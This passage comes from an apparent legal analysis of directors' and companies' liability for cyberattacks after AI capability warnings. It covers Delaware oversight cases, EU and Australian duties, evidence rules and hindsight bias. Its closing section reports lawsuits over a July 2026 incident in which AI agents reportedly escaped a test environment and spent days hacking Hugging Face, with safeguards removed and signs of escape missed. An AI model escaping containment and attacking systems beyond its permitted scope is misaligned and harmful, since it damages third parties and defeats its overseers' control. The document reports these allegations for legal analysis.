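Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where the law is much more lenient toward careless directors. A Delaware company may include a clause in its charter that frees directors from paying damages for negligence, even gross negligence, and most listed companies have one. The clause does not cover bad faith, so a shareholder has to show that the directors knew they were failing to do their job.

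The leading case is *In re Caremark* (1996), about a health-care company that had paid roughly $250 million over illegal payments to doctors. Chancellor Allen thought that directors must try in good faith to have a system that brings important information to them. He also said that a claim that they had failed to do so was possibly "the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win on. In *Stone v Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court confirmed that a shareholder can win by showing that the directors either utterly failed to set up a reporting system or had one and consciously ignored the information it produced.

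*Marchand v Barnhill* (2019) showed that a claim against directors for failing in their duty of oversight can survive a motion to dismiss. Blue Bell made little besides ice cream. In 2015 its products caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people, and it had to recall all of them. Managers had received positive tests for listeria in the years before, but no board committee dealt with food safety, and the minutes showed no regular discussion of it. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case continue because the directors had apparently made no effort to monitor food safety, the company's most important legal obligation.

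Shareholders lost the two best-known cases in which they made the same argument about hacking. Some lawyers had expected it to work, since a software company depends on security about as much as an ice-cream maker depends on hygiene.

In 2018 Marriott discovered that intruders had been in Starwood's reservation system since 2014, two years before Marriott bought the hotel group. Marriott first estimated that they had reached the records of up to 500 million guests. Shareholders argued that the directors had learned of weaknesses in Starwood's security after the purchase and let them continue. In *Firemen's Retirement System of St. Louis v Sorenson* (2021), Vice Chancellor Will dismissed the claim. The board and its audit committee had received regular security reports, management had told them it was addressing the weaknesses, and the company had hired outside experts. She accepted that cyber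 security increasingly calls for board oversight, but held that a flawed effort is different from a deliberate failure to act.

The facts of the SolarWinds case were worse for the directors. Intruders working for Russia hid malicious code in an update to the company's network software, and up to 18,000 customers installed it. A committee of directors had heard one briefing on cyber security, in February 2019, and had not reported on it to the full board. The full board had not discussed the subject in the 26 months between the company's flotation and the attack. In *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund v Bingle* (2022), Vice Chancellor Glasscock called the reporting subpar but dismissed the case because the directors had not allowed the company to break any law and nothing suggested bad faith. The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed his decision in 2023.

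The shareholders argued that the February briefing was a red flag because the committee had heard about the threat to companies like SolarWinds. Vice Chancellor Glasscock treated it as an example of a committee doing its job. A general announcement about what AI models can do would probably not count as a red flag either. A board that puts the Five Eyes statement on its agenda, questions the security chief and approves a modest plan will have strengthened its defense under *Caremark*, even if the plan turns out to be useless.

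### Management duties in the European Union and Australia

EU legislation sets out the board's duty. NIS2, a 2022 directive that member states had to apply from October 2024, covers mostly medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, transport, health and digital services. Under Article 20, the management body must approve the organisation's security measures, oversee them and take training, and states must ensure that the body's members can be held liable for infringements. If an essential organisation ignores orders to improve, the authorities can seek a temporary ban on its chief executive. Financial firms instead follow DORA, whose Article 5 makes the management body ultimately responsible for technology risk and requires its members to keep their knowledge up to date.

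NIS2 does not give customers a claim against directors. Germany's implementing law, in force since December 2025, makes managers liable to their own organisation under ordinary company law, so a liquidator could rely on it but a defrauded customer could not. A boiler-servicing company in Lyon would probably be outside the directive.

Directors of the companies that it does cover must approve the security measures, so they lack the distance from security decisions that protected SolarWinds' directors and cannot say the subject never came up. The measures must also suit the risk, and directors who approved a monthly update cycle in early 2025 endorsed a judgment about attackers that the events of 2026 have made out of date. An authority could reasonably ask when they last reviewed it.

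The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) can sue directors without waiting for a shareholder or liquidator to act, but it has so far brought its main cyber cases against companies. One was against RI Advice, which licensed a network of financial advisers who suffered nine cyber incidents between 2014 and 2020. In one incident, an intruder had access to a file server for months. In *ASIC v RI Advice Group* (2022), the Federal Court declared that the company had broken its duties as a licence holder by failing to manage cyber risk adequately. Justice Rofe held that experts, not public expectations, determine what is adequate, and accepted that nobody can reduce the risk to zero. RI Advice paid A$750,000 towards ASIC's costs but no penalty.

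In February 2026 the Federal Court ordered FIIG Securities, a bond dealer, to pay a A$2.5 million penalty. An employee had downloaded a malicious file in May 2023, and intruders took about 385 gigabytes of data. According to ASIC, the company learned of the problem only when the government's cyber security centre contacted it on 2 June, and it did not start to investigate until six days later. That warning named the company and concerned an attack already under way, so it was far more specific and immediate than a capability announcement.

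ASIC sued no directors in either case, but a director who carelessly lets a company break the law can breach section 180 of the Corporations Act, the Australian counterpart of section 174, by exposing the company to penalties. ASIC used this argument successfully against Emmanuel and Julie Cassimatis, whose company Storm Financial had given unsuitable advice to people near retirement. The court fined each of them A$70,000 in 2018, even though they were Storm's only shareholders and their conduct had harmed no other shareholder. Joe Longo, then ASIC's chair, said in 2023 that boards which failed to give cyber security enough priority risked breaching their duties. ASIC could have made the same argument against FIIG's directors.

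### When the warning reaches the board

Whether a warning changes the outcome for directors depends on how specific it is and on whether a legal duty comes with it.

In a hypothetical case set in August 2026, the security chief of a New York insurer incorporated in Delaware tells the board that the company is missing its own deadlines for repairing flaws that criminals already use. Part 500 requires timely repairs, prioritized by risk, and a board that understands cyber security well enough to oversee it. Every April the chief executive and the security chief must also certify that the company materially complied in the previous year, or admit that it did not. If the directors note the report and do nothing, a shareholder can point to a red flag and a law that the company was breaking, both of which were missing in *Bingle*. The NYDFS letters add little to this claim except proof that delay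 had become more dangerous.

Without a binding rule, even a direct warning may not be enough to make directors liable in Delaware. If SolarWinds' directors had behaved in 2026 as they did in 2019, the court would probably have reached the same result, because neither Anthropic nor AISI can create a legal obligation. The directors would be in a more awkward position, though, because a 2023 US Securities and Exchange Commission rule requires listed companies to describe the board's oversight of cyber risk in their annual reports. A board that had not discussed the subject for 26 months would have to disclose that or make a false statement.

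Executives often receive the warning first. NYDFS addressed its AI advisory to security chiefs, not directors. In a 2023 case about McDonald's, a Delaware judge held that officers owe a duty of oversight within their own areas, so a security chief who kept the advisory to himself would take on some of the risk personally. That gives him a reason to make sure the board hears about it, as *NYDFS Issues Two Industry Letters Addressing Heightened Cybersecurity Risks* (Alvarez, Gaul and colleagues, 2026) advises.

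Directors of euro-area banks are the least able to plead ignorance. Buch wrote to their chief executives that responsibility lies primarily with the management body, and asked them to fix without delay the weaknesses that ECB inspectors had already found. Because 92% of lenders had deficiencies, the supervisor has probably already described a weakness to most of these boards. A capability announcement is a poor basis for a claim against such a director, but a good claim could rest on an old inspection finding that the board left open after July 2026.

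Calder's liquidator would still have to prove that the directors' carelessness caused the loss. He would need to show that a careful board would have discussed the ministers' letter, that the discussion would have led to a telephone call, that the contractor would have recommended faster updates, and that Calder would have paid for them before November. Calder's customers don't have to prove any of those steps. For their claim about the update, they only have to show that a reasonable company would have installed it in time to keep the intruder out.

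## How foreseeability is proved after the event

Calder's customers would probably reach trial at least two years after the attack. They would have to show what a careful heating company should have expected in November 2026, and whoever decided the case would already know about the theft, the fake bill and the man in hospital. Much would depend on what people had written before the attack and how far the rules of evidence let a court use it.

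### Proving that a warning existed

A claimant could offer Anthropic's announcement to prove that Calder had been warned, or to prove that Mythos Preview could do what Anthropic described. Under the U.S. Federal Rules of Evidence, hearsay is an out-of-court statement offered to prove that its contents are true, and judges generally exclude it. A warning offered to prove notice is not hearsay. A driver who hears a stranger shout that the bridge ahead is down has a reason to slow down, whether or not the stranger is right. The customers could therefore show a jury the announcement without calling anyone from Anthropic, if they also had evidence that Calder saw it or should have heard of it.

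Notice does not prove how likely an attack was, so the customers also need evidence that criminals could turn a published fix into an exploit quickly. CAISI's test results might come in under a hearsay exception for the findings of official investigations. Anthropic's own figures would be easy to use against Anthropic, because a party's own statements are admissible against it, but harder to use against Calder. English judges, by contrast, can admit hearsay in civil cases under the Civil Evidence Act 1995 and decide how much weight to give it.

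Jurors may not keep the two purposes apart. A judge can instruct them to treat the announcement only as proof of notice, or exclude it if the risk of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value as evidence. Calder might do best to admit that it knew hackers were a serious threat, then argue that a headline about thousands of zero-days would add only drama. I expect that to work against a general complaint about poor security, but not against the complaint about the 19 days, because the dispute there is over whether Calder knew how fast attackers had become.

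An expert witness would fill most of the gaps. The customers' expert could explain where a firm like Calder gets its security news, what a competent IT contractor was telling clients that summer, and how quickly criminals were turning published fixes into attacks. In American federal courts, experts may rely on inadmissible material if others in their field reasonably would. An expert might rely on a briefing from SANS, a security-training organisation, which concluded that once AI can find flaws cheaply, "the standard for what constitutes reasonable defensive effort shifts". The expert could cite the briefing to show what security professionals were hearing, but the court decides what the law requires, and American judges generally do not let experts tell jurors the answer.

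### What the defendant wrote down

Calder's own files would be better evidence of what it knew than anything Anthropic published. In England, a party to an ordinary civil claim normally has to disclose documents that harm its own case as well as those that help it. American discovery is broader and covers almost any relevant document that is not privileged.

Law firms sent their clients notes about Mythos within weeks. Lowenstein Sandler's *Claude Mythos Preview Raises the Stakes for Cyber Risk and Security Vulnerabilities* told companies that boards, regulators and customers would increasingly expect them to know how quickly they could repair their exposed systems. If Calder's managing director forwarded such a note to the IT contractor and asked "do we need to worry about this?", the customers would no longer need to rely on constructive knowledge. The forwarded message would be dated evidence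 that the director had read the note, and any reply from the contractor could be used as well.

Many companies keep a risk register, a list that scores each danger and names somebody to deal with it. An entry from May 2026 that rated AI-driven attacks "high" and left the action column blank would badly damage Calder's defence. A better entry would record that the remote-access software would get updates within a week, and that the booking server would stay on a monthly cycle because an update had crashed it in February. Even if the choice turned out badly, a judge could read the reason Calder recorded before anyone knew the outcome.

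Internal policies on AI and security raise a different problem, because they often promise more than the company does. Och (2026), in *Negligence & AI*, warns that claimants can present a company's statement of best practice as a duty it set itself and then failed to meet. She advises companies to adopt realistic policies that they can show they follow. She writes mainly about companies that build or use AI, but the advice applies equally to security policies. New York's highest court limited the danger in *Sherman v Robinson* (1992), holding that breaking an internal rule is no evidence of negligence where the rule demands more than reasonable care. A company there can set itself a 24-hour target without every miss becoming proof of negligence. The British data-protection regulator is less forgiving, as Capita found.

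### Legal privilege

Companies often involve lawyers to try to keep their most damaging documents out of court. Privilege protects confidential communications with a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice, and some documents that a party prepares for litigation. It does not protect the underlying facts, and copying in a solicitor does not make a risk register privileged.

The leading English case on accident reports is *Waugh v British Railways Board* (1979). After a railwayman died in a collision, the Board prepared an internal report, partly to improve safety and partly for its solicitors. The House of Lords ordered the Board to hand it to his widow because preparing for litigation was not the report's dominant purpose.

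Hacked companies have also struggled to keep investigation reports from claimants. After a 2019 data theft at the American bank Capital One, the bank's lawyers hired Mandiant to investigate. In 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank to give the claimants Mandiant's report. Capital One already had a contract with Mandiant for similar work, and had shared the report with about fifty employees, four regulators and its accountant, so the court concluded that it would have commissioned much the same report without any lawsuit. Australia's Full Federal Court reached a similar result in 2024 over Deloitte's report on the hacking of the telecoms company Optus. The American retailer Target had more success in 2015 because it had run separate investigations for ordinary business and for its lawyers.

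Mayer Brown (2024) observed that claimants' lawyers now file class actions within days of a company's notice that it has been hacked. A company can therefore truthfully say that it expected litigation, but to claim privilege over its investigation report, it must still show that litigation was the reason for the report. Privilege matters less to foreseeability than companies may hope, because it is most useful for investigations after an attack, whereas the minutes, registers and test reports that show what a company knew were written before the attack for business reasons.

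### Repairs made after the attack

If Calder moves to weekly updates in December, the customers would like to argue that it could have done so in October. Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence prevents them from using the change to prove negligence, and most states have a similar rule. Without such rules, a company might hesitate to make its systems safer while a claim was pending. The change is also weak evidence of earlier carelessness, since the attack taught Calder something. In an English railway case of 1869, Baron Bramwell refused to hold that "because the world gets wiser as it gets older, therefore it was foolish before".

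The rule still lets in some evidence of later changes. If Calder testifies that its old booking system made weekly updates impossible, the customers can use the December change to rebut that. The rule also covers only measures taken after the harm, so a July decision to speed up updates starting in January is admissible. Many courts apply it only to a defendant's own repairs and would admit Fellgate's later changes to its software against Calder. Several federal courts also treat an investigation report as an analysis, not a repair, so the company has to rely on privilege to keep it out.

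English judges have no equivalent rule but give later repairs little weight. Under section 5C of the New South Wales Civil Liability Act, a later precaution does not of itself affect liability or amount to an admission.

### Judging with the outcome in mind

English and American courts must judge Calder by what it could have known at the time, but psychologists have repeatedly found that people are bad at this.

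In Baruch Fischhoff's 1975 experiments, students read about a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and estimated how likely each of four outcomes had been. Some were not told how the war ended, and the others were told that one of the four outcomes had happened. On average, students who were not told the result gave a British victory a probability of about 34%, while those told that the British had won gave it about 57%. In a further experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, and they still gave inflated figures. Knowing the result had changed how they read the evidence, and they were largely unaware of it.

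In 1995, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested hindsight bias in negligence judgments by asking participants whether a city should pay someone to watch a drawbridge in winter, when debris might catch under it and flood nearby property. One group heard the evidence as if at a planning hearing before the winter, and another heard parallel evidence as if at a trial after a flood. Both groups were told to treat the precaution as necessary if a flood was more than 10% likely, the point above which the expected loss exceeded the cost of the precaution under Hand's formula. At the hearing, 24% thought the city should take the precaution, while 57% of those at the trial thought it had been negligent not to.

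Later work broadly supports these results. Reid Hastie and colleagues (1999) found a similar gap in judgments about a train derailment. About a third of people judging in advance would have made the railway stop using a dangerous stretch of track, but about two thirds of those who knew of the accident would have made it pay punitive damages. A 2021 replication of one of Fischhoff's experiments, with 890 participants, again found the bias. Its size varies, however, and a 1991 review of 122 studies found that the average effect was small.

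Judges decide almost all English negligence trials without a jury, so tests on judges are especially relevant to Calder. Chris Guthrie, Rachlinski and Andrew Wistrich (2001) gave 167 American federal magistrate judges the facts of a case and one of three invented results on appeal, then asked which result had been most likely. About 82% of the judges told that the appeal court had upheld the decision chose that result, compared with 28% and 40% in the other two groups. Aileen Oeberst and Ingke Goeckenjan (2016) found that German judges who knew of a harmful outcome thought it more foreseeable and were readier to find negligence. But when Rachlinski, Guthrie and Wistrich (2011) asked some 900 judges whether the police had good enough grounds for a search, knowing that the search had found something made little difference to their rulings. Detailed case law on searches may have kept those rulings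 steady, and there is no comparable body of law on reasonable security.

A dramatic warning could make hindsight bias worse. David Wasserman, Richard Lempert and Hastie (1991) found that the bias was strong when people had a solid explanation for an outcome and weak when they attributed it to chance. Anthropic's April announcement that machines could do this would give jurors a satisfying explanation for the November intrusion, even if Calder's intruder used a method from 2015. The claimant's lawyer also chooses which warning to show the jury. Calder received dozens in 2026, about several different dangers, and the jury would see the one that came true. Monroy, in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, expects a similar reaction in cases against companies that deploy AI agents, where jurors may treat even unexpected behaviour as foreseeable and as proof of weak safeguards.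 Nobody appears to have tested the effect of an AI announcement on mock jurors, so its size is unknown.

Some of what looks like hindsight bias is reasonable inference. A burglary is some evidence that the locks were poor, but a single burglary is weak evidence. A company that takes a sensible 3% annual risk will still see the harm occur about once every 33 years on average.

Kamin and Rachlinski warned a third group that hindsight is always perfect and asked its members to imagine how events might have turned out differently, but the group's verdicts were no more lenient. Merrie Jo Stallard and Debra Worthington (1998) had more success when the defence lawyer's closing speech urged mock jurors not to judge with hindsight. Judges can also split a trial so that jurors hear the evidence on care before the evidence on harm, although jurors in a data-theft case can still guess that a theft occurred.

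Rachlinski argued in 1998 that courts do better to rely on standards that existed before the accident. A judge therefore has good reason to give the 14-day limit in Cyber Essentials more weight than an expert's opinion, formed in 2028, about what was obviously necessary in 2026. The limit hurts Calder's case, but it would protect a company that took 12 days to patch and was attacked on the eleventh. For the same reason, Calder's lawyers should show the judge every warning it received that year in date order, noting the action requested in each.

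### Whether it pays not to know

All this seems to reward a company for learning and writing as little as possible. The economist W. Kip Viscusi found in 2000 that mock jurors gave a car maker little credit for weighing the cost of a safety improvement before rejecting it, and tended to punish the company more for having done so. A lawyer who has read that study may be tempted to advise against keeping a risk register.

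Advice to keep no records would be poor advice for a company facing an ordinary negligence claim. Constructive knowledge, meaning what the company should have known, does not depend on its files, and empty files contain nothing that might excuse it. Empty files are even worse under data-protection law, where the company has the burden of proof.

Ignorance protects a defendant more where the law requires actual knowledge. A Delaware shareholder has to prove bad faith, a claimant in Utah has to prove actual notice to defeat the statutory defence, and juries usually award punitive damages only for something worse than carelessness. But in *Global-Tech Appliances v SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court treated a company as knowing a fact because it believed the fact was probably true and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. A board that told its security chief to stop sending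 reports would risk the same treatment, while a board that never thought to ask for reports would be safer. According to Law360's *Operational AI Washing*, the Delaware courts had not yet issued a final decision applying *Caremark* to failures in governing AI.

English company law may be moving the other way. The abstract in *Shiguematsu on Who Is Responsible for Corporate Ignorance?* (Legal Theory Blog, 2026) argues that section 174 of the Companies Act, the *Barings* decision and the 2024 governance code for listed companies already contain the elements of a duty to organise what a company knows. Courts still lack a way to decide which director is responsible when information held within the company never reached the board.

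### Lawsuits that cite AI developers' warnings

As of early December 2026, there was no known complaint, judgment or settlement in which data breach victims relied on a frontier AI announcement to prove that the hacked organisation had been careless. This is partly because victims often learn of a theft months later. The lawsuits that do cite such warnings are against the developers, and none had reached a reported judgment.

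| Claimant | Defendants | Filed in 2026 | Main allegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | OpenAI | June | Misrepresented the safety of ChatGPT |
| A public-interest law group | OpenAI | 29 September | Liable for its agents' attack on Hugging Face |
| Eight states | OpenAI | October | ChatGPT coached users to harm themselves or others |
| Four non-profit groups | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceX | 12 November | Unfair business practices that create a public nuisance |
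| California | OpenAI | November | Unfair business practices and public nuisance |

The non-profit groups make the most direct use of developers' warnings. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes the companies' leaders on the chance of catastrophe and alleges that the companies know they cannot reliably control their systems. It also cites Anthropic's stock-market filing of 10 November, which warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The groups want a court order halting development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). They are not claiming damages for negligence, so the complaint shows how to plead knowledge but not how much care a company owes.

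California's case is closer to an ordinary argument about foreseeability. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* concerns the July attack, in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and spent about two and a half days hacking Hugging Face. The state argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. It alleges that OpenAI assured the public of strict control, removed the safeguards it builds into its public models, and ignored or missed signs of escape in the weeks before the attack. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that California also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling the state's investigation.

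If California proves those missed signs, they will matter more than any announcement about what the models could do, because they are the equivalent of a message telling Calder that somebody was already inside its network. The public-interest group similarly alleges in its suit that OpenAI knew its agents were running without proper safeguards (Law360, *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*). It argues that OpenAI "is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI is still an open legal question (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*).

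The state cases about ChatGPT's users have little to do with hacking, though Florida has asked the judge in its case to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. That motion was still pending in mid-November.
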